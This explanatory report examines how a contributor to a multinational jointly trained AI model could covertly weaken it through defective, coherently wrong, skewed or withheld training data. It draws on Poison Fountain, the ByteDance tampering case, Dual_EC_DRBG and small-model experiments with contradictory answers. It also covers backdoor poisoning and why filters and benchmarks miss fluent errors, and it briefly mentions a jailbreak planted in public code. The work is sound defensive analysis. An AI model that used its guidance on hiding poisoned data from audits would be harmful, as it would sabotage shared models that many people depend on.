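# Covert weakening of a jointly trained AI model through contributed training data

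## What a data contributor to a shared model could damage

A joint model is an AI model that several states or institutions build together by pooling computing power, money, staff and data. Each member that supplies training data is a contributor and has some influence over what the model will be good at. A contributor could use that influence to make the model worse in a chosen field, such as cyber defence or a branch of chemistry, by supplying data that is poor, subtly wrong or badly balanced, or by withholding its good data. Either would be a capability-degrading contribution, which leaves the model weaker in that field for every user. Nobody has publicly documented a state doing this, but the question is still practical because governments have begun to set up joint AI laboratories and a careless contributor can do the same damage as a hostile one.

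### Joint models, planned and under way

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for a joint model. Their memo, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses what they call AI bridge powers, countries that have real talent, data and computing capacity but are too small to keep up with the most advanced models alone. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

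They point out that most of the data a leading model needs is already public on the internet. Data that experts have labelled and annotated is expensive, and private owners usually hold it. Members could share the cost of cleaning and labelling, pool data from specialised domains, and add their own proprietary datasets and sometimes those of their domestic industries.

According to the memo's notes, members might contribute funding, computing power, data or talent, and receive licensing rights in proportion. If a project measured data contributions by volume, a member would gain more rights by supplying more data, whatever its quality. The notes also describe federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This lets a country keep full control of its datasets, but the other members may never see the documents and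 so cannot check them.

*Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey for Uppsala University, renewed the argument using the example of cyber defence. In June the US government had ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking and defensive skills, ten days after European bodies first gained access to it. The government lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to have models that no foreign government can switch off, and suggest starting with a small group of countries, some of which might bring "specialised datasets". A covert weakness in such a model would do harm in cyber defence, the same field they use to argue for building one.

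Such a project now exists in part. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. The laboratory has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The risk discussed here comes from contributed data, so how far it applies to EFAI will depend on whether its members also come to pool data.

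Other projects are further along but have a different make-up. In June 2026 the EU chose the EUROPA consortium to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). OpenEuroLLM, covered in ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*, brings together universities and companies from several countries, and its researchers have promised to release the data along with the model. Outsiders could then inspect every source, unlike in the federated arrangement.

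Other plans are at an earlier stage. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, gathered about 30 people in Paris in May 2026 to sketch a frontier model that a consortium would build, according to its *Project Tapestry*. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre, with ultimate control staying with the member countries. A contributor under suspicion would then presumably have a say in how the project investigated it.

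Joint projects exist, but judging by public announcements so far, a frontier model to which several states contribute their own private data is still a plan.

### How data becomes skill

A language model is a program that predicts text. To train it, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run long sequences of them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems because all of these help with prediction.

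Nothing in this procedure checks whether a text is true. If most documents on a compound give the wrong melting point, the model learns to predict the wrong melting point.

Training loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. When the model gives the correct token a probability p, the penalty is −ln(p): about 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.30 for 10%, and zero for certainty. The training loss is the average penalty over all tokens. Because it is an average, it divides neatly among fields:

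L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here each numbered L is the loss in one field, and each w is that field's mixture share, the fraction of training tokens that comes from it. If a field had a mixture share of 0.5% and its loss on sound text rose by 0.4, a serious setback, the overall loss would rise by 0.005 × 0.4, or 0.002. An engineer watching the overall loss curve would be unlikely to notice.

Measuring the loss on the contributor's own documents may not help either. A model can learn to predict text with systematic errors about as well as it predicts correct text, so the loss curve looks normal. The test has to use correct text from another source.

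This first stage, pre-training, uses most of the text. Post-training follows and uses much smaller collections of worked examples and expert judgements, so the same quantity of data makes up a far larger share. Abecassis and colleagues imagine members sharing the pre-training while their domestic companies specialise in post-training and applications. All of those companies would inherit any weakness in the shared base model.

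### Measuring a loss of skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. These scores make losses hard to compare, because the same drop can mean very different increases in mistakes. A fall from 50% to 49% means only 2% more mistakes, while a fall from 99% to 98% means twice as many.

Log odds deal with this. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. A score of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 1.39 and 95% gives 2.94. On this scale, the fall from 50% to 49% is about 0.04, and the fall from 99% to 98% is about 0.70. A drop of 0.69 means that the odds have halved, whether the model started out weak or strong.

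A regression is a fall in a benchmark score relative to some baseline. The easiest baseline is the previous model, but it is crude. If the old model scored 70% in toxicology and the new one scores 74% when it should have reached 80%, the new model looks like an improvement. A forecast from the trend in smaller or earlier models would reveal the six-point shortfall, if the trend is reliable. A matched control comes closest to proof. This is a model trained in the same way on the same amount of data, with only the suspect content replaced by sound content.

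A full-size matched control means paying for the training twice. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, so a consortium is unlikely to repeat one to settle a suspicion about a single member. If a new project has included the contributor since its first training run, it also has no earlier joint model free of that contributor's influence.

### Backdoors and lost skill

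Much of the worry about tampering with training data concerns backdoors. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of questions without finding the backdoor, because the model otherwise behaves normally.

Lost skill has no trigger, so the model is worse at the field for every user, all the time. A decent test of that field should in principle show the damage, which makes lost skill easier to detect than damage that appears only on a trigger, but someone has to have written that test. General benchmarks can miss the damage. If a test suite averages 50 subjects equally, a ten-point drop in one of them lowers the average by 0.2 points.

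If a tester finds a trigger phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, that is fairly strong evidence that somebody planted it. A poor score in toxicology could come from a bad filter, a thin literature, a change in the training recipe or chance, and a contributor can truthfully point to all of these as possible causes. The hard part with lost skill is showing what caused it, and proving intent is harder still.

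A contributor that makes the joint model less capable also harms itself if it relies on that model. Sabotage makes most sense for a member with a good model of its own, because that member loses little when the shared model is weak and may gain an edge over its partners. Such a member also has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold its best data, even if it intends no sabotage.

### Routes to lost skill

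The most straightforward way to weaken the model is to contribute low-quality data. A model learns little from garbled, repetitive or shallow text, and because developers train on a limited number of tokens, every useless document may displace a useful one. Filters and human readers can catch a fair amount of this material. Low quality is also the fault most likely to be unintentional, since many archives are in poor condition.

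Subtly wrong data contains false values, faulty procedures or wrong labels, but it is harder to spot because the documents are fluent and look professional. Random errors partly cancel out. Coherent errors all follow the same false rule, so each document reinforces the others and the model can learn the rule. An honest institution can also produce coherent errors, for instance by using a badly calibrated instrument for ten years.

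A skewed mixture of documents can weaken a model even if every document is true. A chemistry collection might include many textbook reactions and almost no failed ones, so a model trained on it would get little practice in recognising what doesn't work. Fact-checking the documents would not reveal the imbalance, which shows only when someone compares the collection with what the field contains.

Holding data back is the extreme case of a skewed mixture. An auditor has no data to inspect and must work out what is missing, and the member may be the only party that knows. The member will often have legitimate reasons for refusing, such as privacy law, trade secrets, or national security. A matched control is also hard to build, because it would have to contain the withheld data. The useful quantity here is the retained fraction, the share of a field's training data that remains after some is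 withheld.

### A small share of the total, most of one field

A minor contributor to a joint model can matter a great deal if its data is concentrated in one field. Suppose the model trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which 50 billion (0.5%) belong to one field. A member that contributes 30 billion tokens, all in that field, supplies 0.3% of the model's training data but 60% of the field's.

| What the member does | Share of all planned tokens affected | What the field then contains |
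|---|---|---|
| Supplies sound data | 0% | 50 billion sound tokens |
| Supplies data of which half is defective | 0.15% | 35 billion sound, 15 billion defective |
| Supplies only defective data | 0.3% | 20 billion sound, 30 billion defective |
| Supplies nothing | 0.3% | 20 billion sound; retained fraction 40% |

A project that checked its contributors in order of size would get to this one last.

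The effect of the member's errors also depends on whether they agree. Suppose the member's 60% of the documents all get some fact wrong, the others all get it right, and every document is the same length. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each appears in 6% of the documents, and the right answer is still the most common at 40%. If the errors all agree, the same wrong answer appears in 60% of the documents, and the log odds of the right answer, going by frequency alone, are ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Real models do not simply count how often each answer appears, so this calculation is a starting point for experiments rather than a forecast of a model's output.

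When data is missing, developers can partly compensate by repeating the remaining 20 billion tokens two and a half times, which brings the field back to its planned 0.5% of training. But repetition does not restore the lost variety, and if the missing documents covered topics that no other member's data covers, the model will not see those topics.

Supplying 60% of a field's data does not mean supplying 60% of the model's skill in that field. Knowledge carries over between fields: a model learns a lot about cyber defence from ordinary programming text. The other members' documents may also repeat much of what this member's data contains. As Abecassis and colleagues note, most training data is public, so a single member is likely to dominate only where there is little public data. The percentage also depends on how the field is defined. The same 30 billion tokens might be 5% of the data on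 chemistry, 60% of the data on toxicology and nearly all of the data on one class of poisons. A benchmark for chemistry as a whole could miss a gap that a toxicologist would find quickly.

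## Threat assessments and recorded cases

There is no documented case of a state degrading a joint model, so any estimate of the risk has to rest on analysts' reasoning and on partly similar cases. Analysts mostly consider outside hackers or rogue employees rather than a member that has been invited to supply data.

### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report aimed at the US government, distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it work for the attacker, for instance through a backdoor or a consistent political slant. Deliberately contributing data that degrades a model's capabilities is sabotage in this sense. The report is mostly about subversion. In its main real-world example, which is also subversion, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories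 in 2025 that later let users get around the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about sabotage, partly because they think performance monitoring and benchmarks would reveal it fairly easily. That is reasonable for a broad loss of ability, but in a single field, the member with the data will often also have the experts needed to write the test. A project might well ask the toxicologists who supplied its toxicology data to write the toxicology benchmark. If the data contains a coherent error, the answer key may contain it too, and the model would then score well.

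Direct tampering with a finished model is easier to catch than defective training data. Developers save snapshots during training and record the loss at each one. The loss jumps if someone alters the parameters, but not if the defective data has been in the mixture from the start.

A fault is also easier to notice than to trace. Banerjee and Aarne write that political slant is easy to detect, but that it is difficult to find the examples responsible among trillions of training tokens, or to remove the slant without harming the model in other ways. The same is probably true of lost skill. The members of a joint project do at least know which of them supplied each dataset.

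They also think sabotage is unlikely at present capability levels. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI. They think AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons, and states have historically reserved sabotage for targets like nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons. It may be changing already, since the US order restricting Claude Mythos 5 suggests that at least one government treats such models as strategic assets.

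Limited resources are less of an obstacle for a member of the joint project than for the attackers considered in threat assessments. A foreign intelligence service would have to spend money, and perhaps use up undisclosed software flaws, to break into an AI company. A member already has the data and an agreed way to deliver it, and withholding data takes no effort.

An outsider who plants text on the web cannot control whether it survives filtering, whether developers select it for training, or whether it has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". A project member avoids most of this uncertainty because the project has asked for its data and may even tell it how the filters work, which Banerjee and Aarne consider a major advantage of insiders. The member still can't be sure of the effect, since other members' documents may offset the damage, and unlike the outsider,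 it submits the data under its own name.

Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. That figure does not carry over to weakening a model's skill in a subject. A backdoor can use an odd phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts it. False documents about toxicology, for example, have to compete with all the accurate ones in the training data, so an attacker could need far more of them.

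### What a member stands to gain and lose

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers of AI systems, deterred mainly by the diplomatic damage and possible retaliation they would face if caught. A member of a joint project could also lose its place in the project, its licensing rights and its say over a model it helped pay for. It would also have to use the weakened model itself, unless it had a better one.

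A member might be tempted to weaken the joint model because the weakness can hurt a rival more than itself. For example, one member might have a strong national cyber agency with its own tools, while a partner's hospitals and power companies rely on the joint model for their defence. Poor cyber skills in that model would do the first member little harm but the partner a lot. If the first member spies on the partner, or competes with it in selling security products, it may count some of that harm as a gain.

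In rough terms, sabotage pays only if

kR > M + pC

where R is the harm to the rival, k is the fraction of that harm the member counts as its own gain, M is the member's own loss from the weaker model, p is the probability of exposure and C is the cost of exposure. With invented values of R = 10, k = 0.5, M = 2 and C = 40, sabotage pays only if the probability of exposure is below (5 − 2)/40, or 7.5%. If the member needed the field as much as its rival does, so that M was also 10, sabotage wouldn't pay even with no risk of exposure.

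Withholding data looks much more attractive by this reasoning. A member caught doing it risks little because it can cite privacy law or trade secrets, and it can still use the data in its own models. If members do weaken a joint model for their own advantage, they will probably do it far more often by withholding good data than by supplying false data.

Among close allies, k should be small. The seven governments behind the European Future AI Initiative, for example, are all members of both the EU and NATO. But an honest member could still contribute sabotaged data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that foreign intelligence services recruit insiders. A hostile state that recruited one archivist at an honest institution would lose nothing from a weaker joint model, and the institution would take much of the blame. Their report recommends extra scrutiny of all data from outside suppliers and calls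 for research on how suppliers could credibly show that nobody has tampered with it.

The law may not deter insiders much either. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no US court has tested whether the main computer crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is an openly declared attempt to make AI models worse using bad data with no trigger. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays an interview by The Register, a technology news site, with an unnamed participant who said the members work for major US AI companies. The participant described the material as code with logic errors and other bugs. The members state on the project's website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

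Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the project's server, which generates a new piece of faulty code or text for each request.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of these pieces in August 2026. Three of the researchers read a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 219 (68%). Broken logic was the most common fault overall, and 42% of the prose documents stated an invented fact. One program wrote an empty value exactly when there was real data to write. A fluent sports report described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

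Zhang and colleagues found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in the January to June 2026 crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training datasets draw on, and all of them came from the developer's own server. FineWeb, a training dataset built from that archive, contains more than 443 million documents from two of the archive's crawls. Commercial crawlers may have picked up more Poison Fountain documents, but their owners don't publish what they collect. Outsiders' text can also get into training data through public comments on web pages, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

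For a joint project, how well filters catch fluent errors matters more than Poison Fountain's reach. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four public filtering systems. The one built for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, passed 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. That result assumes the faulty code has already reached a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from repositories. The three text systems passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose. They rejected text because of its format, and none checked whether it was true.

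Language models did little better. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human annotators and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the Poison Fountain material, and neither they nor Landymore reported damage to any existing model. Poison Fountain shows that people will try to poison training data and that standard filters can miss fluent errors, but it is still unknown whether those errors would make a model noticeably worse.

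A joint project can also have specialists read part of each contribution, which web-scale developers can't easily do. If two thirds of the documents were defective, a competent reader would almost certainly notice within the first ten. If only 1% were defective, the reader would need to read about 300 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and an honest archive might well contain errors at that rate too.

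### Tampering at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Wu (2024), writing for the technology site TechNode, cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern was frustrated with how the team allocated resources. By that account, the intern used a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to insert destructive code into ByteDance's shared models. Training became unstable and fell short of expectations, and an internal machine-learning team could not find the cause.

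ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the tampering took place in June and July, and the intern has repeatedly denied involvement. Mo and Goh (2024), writing for Reuters, cite a Chinese legal newspaper's report that an internal memo alleged "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". The company says its large language models were unaffected and rejects rumours of more than $10 million in damage.

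None of these accounts mentions tampering with training data, so the case doesn't show how well bad data would work. But if Jiemian is right, engineers with full access to their own company's systems watched a training run go wrong and couldn't explain it. A project spread over several countries would find it harder to explain such a failure. Its members might also have the same motive for sabotage, since they will have to agree on how to divide computing time.

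### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, is the closest precedent for a state weakening a technical product that others adopted in good faith. Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published guidance recommending four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

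The method relies on two fixed constants. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number linking them. With that number and a short stretch of the generator's output, that person could predict all its later output. This showed that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone had built one.

In September 2013, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had deliberately sabotaged the method, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). The Benton Institute's summary of that story, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, adds that, according to the documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. The NSA had also reportedly given the security company RSA $10 million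 to make the method the default in its BSAFE software, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014).

NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* dropped the method on 21 April 2014, and the final version followed in June 2015. Even then, NIST cited only "concerns that it might contain a weakness". The affair also led NIST to review how it develops standards.

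Seven years passed between the published warning and the algorithm's withdrawal, although any cryptographer could read the algorithm. Only leaked internal documents pointed to a culprit. A consortium investigating one of its own members would be unlikely to get such evidence.

Dual_EC_DRBG is an imperfect precedent because its suspected weakness was closer to a backdoor than to lost skill. Only someone with the secret number could exploit it, so the NSA could in principle weaken other people's encryption without weakening its own. A contributor can't exempt itself from a joint model's lost skill. Some users of Dual_EC_DRBG could also fix their product by switching to another generator, while a joint model would need further training on sound data, if any other member had it.

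### Bad data without bad intent

Much bad data does not come from sabotage. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots-language Wikipedia, many of them in English with Scots-looking spellings. The teenager had started at 12 and apparently meant to help. The problem took years to become widely known. Little other text in Scots exists online, so a language model that learned Scots from Wikipedia would have learned much of it from one person's consistent errors.

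In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) checked samples from 205 single-language collections of web text from five large public datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The problems were worst in languages with little text online. Small scientific fields may be similarly vulnerable because few people can judge the material.

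Most raw text from the general web is also unsuitable. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,904 unfiltered responses from Common Crawl, and 28.1% were in English. Only 8.7% of the sample passed the filters for FineWeb, an English dataset. If every page that passed was English, the filters rejected about 69% of the English pages.

The same filters can also reject good pages. They threw out 99.7% of 2,000 genuine technical documents from seven open-source software projects. A joint project that used these filters could discard nearly all of a member's sound documentation, and the resulting model might then do badly on the subjects it covered, through no fault of the member.

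Ordinary code also has faults. Zhang and colleagues checked Python files that use the language's standard library for references to things that don't exist in it. They found such references in 3.8% of files from The Stack, a large public collection of source code, and in 3.4% of files from Poison Fountain, whose code is deliberately bad.

A bad dataset is weaker evidence of sabotage when honest contributors often submit bad data too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 contributors is a saboteur, that every saboteur's data fails an audit, and that 30% of honest contributors' data also fails. A failed audit then raises the probability that a contributor is a saboteur from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30), or about 3%. If only 1% of honest contributors' data failed, the probability would rise to about 50%.

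## Small models trained on contradictory answers

Training includes no check on whether a text is true, but a model may still learn to favour the right answer when errors differ from one document to the next, because only the right answer follows a pattern. A coherent error also follows a pattern, so the model may not learn to favour the right answer over it.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this most directly in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, training models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on mathematics problems with conflicting answers. Krestnikov later revised the paper and dropped several of its original claims.

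### Measuring a preference for the right answer

In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated one. In the version with coherent errors, the same false rule applies every time. If the rule is that the number outside a bracket multiplies only the first term inside it, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

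Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the right answer, compared with all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false answer))

A model with no preference, which copied the frequencies in its training data, would score exactly 50%. Half the solutions are right, so it would put half its probability on the right answer and half on the wrong ones. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers doesn't affect the score. With five equally likely wrong answers, the score is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%.

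The table shows results for random errors on the main corpus, and for both kinds of error on a second corpus where each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Main corpus, random errors | Second corpus, random errors | Second corpus, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
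| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the 86-million-parameter models favoured the right answer over random errors, and their preference was modest, with a share of 59.0% (log odds of 0.36). When the wrong answers followed a coherent rule, the right answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Shares below 50% may not reflect a preference for the false rule, because its solutions were slightly shorter and therefore easier to predict. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

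The smallest models probably scored very low because they couldn't do the mathematics. Even after training on similar problems with no wrong answers, where the share should be 100%, the 3.5-million-parameter models reached only 64.1%. The test could therefore have missed a weak preference in small models.

Krestnikov also had the models write out their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. This may be the more useful result for a joint project, since users see a model's answers and not its probabilities.

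### Why the first version overstated the effect

The first version of the paper relied on a pairwise test, which compares the right answer with one wrong answer. That gives the right answer an unfair advantage when there are many wrong ones. In the example with five wrong answers, a model that only copies frequencies gives the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The right answer then wins every pair, even though the model is equally likely to answer wrongly.

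The 86-million-parameter model trained on the main corpus ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. The right answer received 77.6% of the probability when compared with a single wrong answer. These results are 37 and 28 points above chance, but the full measure is 9 points above chance. The older tests therefore overstated the effect three- to fourfold.

The correction also undid part of Krestnikov's explanation, which held that training favours the set of answers with the shortest description, so the preference for truth should grow as the false system gets more complicated. In an experiment with one to ten competing false rules, the right answer's share on the full measure fell from 47.9% to 38.7% as rules were added. The experiment had seemed to confirm the explanation because the right answer's success in the pairwise test rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but that rise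 occurred only because the added rules divided the wrong answers' probability among more answers, making each one easier to beat.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims: that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that it appears at every model size, and that coherent errors score below chance. Compression is still one possible explanation for the difference between random and coherent errors, but the experiments don't measure compression.

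### Scattered errors and shared errors

The splitting that made the pairwise test misleading benefits users. When errors are scattered across different wrong answers, a model's single most likely answer can still be correct even if most of the training data is wrong.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on invented facts from 100 simulated sources, each correct on only 20% of the facts and with its own errors. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

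Shared errors don't cancel in this way. Abreu and colleagues found that models could still do well if each source wrote mostly about what it knew. A joint project can't rely on that, because the member supplying most of the data in a field would normally be presumed to be the expert in it.

An older result on images of handwritten digits points to a similar limit. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes models trained on 20 randomly relabelled images for every correctly labelled one. The models worked even when the wrong labels leaned towards particular digits, as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin.

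A coherent error can break that condition. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong answer. The 60% split matches the earlier example, in which one member contributes 60% of a field's documents and all of them repeat one error. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model trained on four wrong solutions for every right one still gave the right answer a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies in its training data.

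Random errors still do damage. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter language model with half of the tokens it had to predict replaced by random ones. Its loss on clean text was 3.59, compared with 2.87 for a model trained on the same amount of correct text without the errors. This rise of 0.72 means the model typically gave the correct next token about half as much probability, though Peng and Jin call the result resilient. Training also failed to converge until they made each batch of text twelve times larger, a problem that engineers on a joint project would notice.

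Some of the lost skill may survive inside the model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular addition (adding numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113), with 80% of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks' output was badly corrupted, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's connections, accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, and memorised errors were hiding it. This repair relied on knowing how a network represents the solution to modular addition, and nobody has a comparable description of how a model represents knowledge of toxicology. A more general method worked less well.

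### Errors that a model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ in more than one way, so Krestnikov ran a control that kept the same set of possible wrong answers and varied only how they were selected for the corpus. When the selection was random, the right answer's share was 54.9% in 474-million-parameter models. The share fell to 43.4% when a single digit in the problem determined the error, a pattern that a model could learn. It was about 49% when the error depended on two or three digits, and 54.8% when it depended on all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the models never learned.

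The contrast held in the largest models. At 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 56.6% with random errors, 43.7% with learnable ones and 49.3% with a single coherent rule. The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. An honest laboratory could produce predictable errors if its instrument's readings drift with room temperature and it records the temperature next to each reading.

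A share below 50% doesn't mean that the models adopted the false pattern, since they may simply have become less sure of the mathematics. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern called for. Combining the two averages gives roughly 43% for the right answer, a little under a quarter for the pattern's wrong answer and a third for other wrong answers. The random and learnable versions also used different individual problems, and Krestnikov's saved results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

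The finding on coherent errors has an exception. In a separate experiment with a false rule built around one fixed number, the right answer's share stayed above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether a model discounts an error during training, and Krestnikov leaves open which other properties of a rule matter.

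### Names swapped in Wikipedia

To test more realistic text, Krestnikov replaced names, places, dates and similar details in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each item had the same replacement throughout the corpus. Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not discount the consistent replacements.

With random replacements, the models preferred the true paragraph in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs, but this figure doesn't measure a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, which allows so many false versions that a model that merely copied frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in nearly every pair. The full measure doesn't help either, because there are too many false versions to list. Even paragraphs with a single replaced item had about 2,800 possible wrong entries, and an 86-million-parameter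 model trained on unaltered text scored 5.6% when it should have scored close to 100%.

### From toy corpora to a joint model

Krestnikov's largest model is very small by current standards. The runs above a billion parameters covered less than half of their training text, and each condition had only one or two runs at each size. Model design may also matter. With random errors, a 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored 51.2%, while a newer design of almost the same size scored 56.8%.

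Half of the training solutions were wrong. One member could not corrupt nearly that large a share of a whole joint model's training data, though it might be able to in a narrow field that it dominates. Smaller shares of wrong solutions may do less harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions lost about five percentage points of accuracy when a quarter of the solutions were completely flawed.

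The tasks are also unusual in that each problem has one right answer, and the models knew almost nothing else that could contradict the false rule. A joint model would also train on textbooks, data from neighbouring fields and other members' documents, any of which might contradict a false rule. Krestnikov found a hint that such cross-checks help. Adding steps that verified the answers raised the smallest models' preference for the right answer from 47.2% to 70.9%, though only on the pairwise test. Larger models that already know a subject may also react differently to false documents.

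Post-training might also remove some errors. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), post-training reduces common misconceptions that models learn from their training data. It is less likely to correct an obscure error in toxicology, particularly if the experts who write the post-training examples come from the institution that made the error.

### What is true and what sounds true

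A model might also discount false text by recognising unreliable sources. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events marked as definitely not having happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether the passage so far has been accurate.

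Researchers trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both assigned at random. The models first memorised the facts and only later developed an internal signal separating true statements from false ones. Llama 3 8B, a much larger public model, also reacted to context, giving the right answer about 4.5 times more probability after two true sentences than after two false ones. But in the small models, "true" meant the most frequent answer in training. If one member's coherent error appeared more often than the correct version in a field's training data, the same mechanism would presumably treat the error as true.

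Models also confuse truth with plausibility when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from two families of public models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They showed each model obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will get these wrong.

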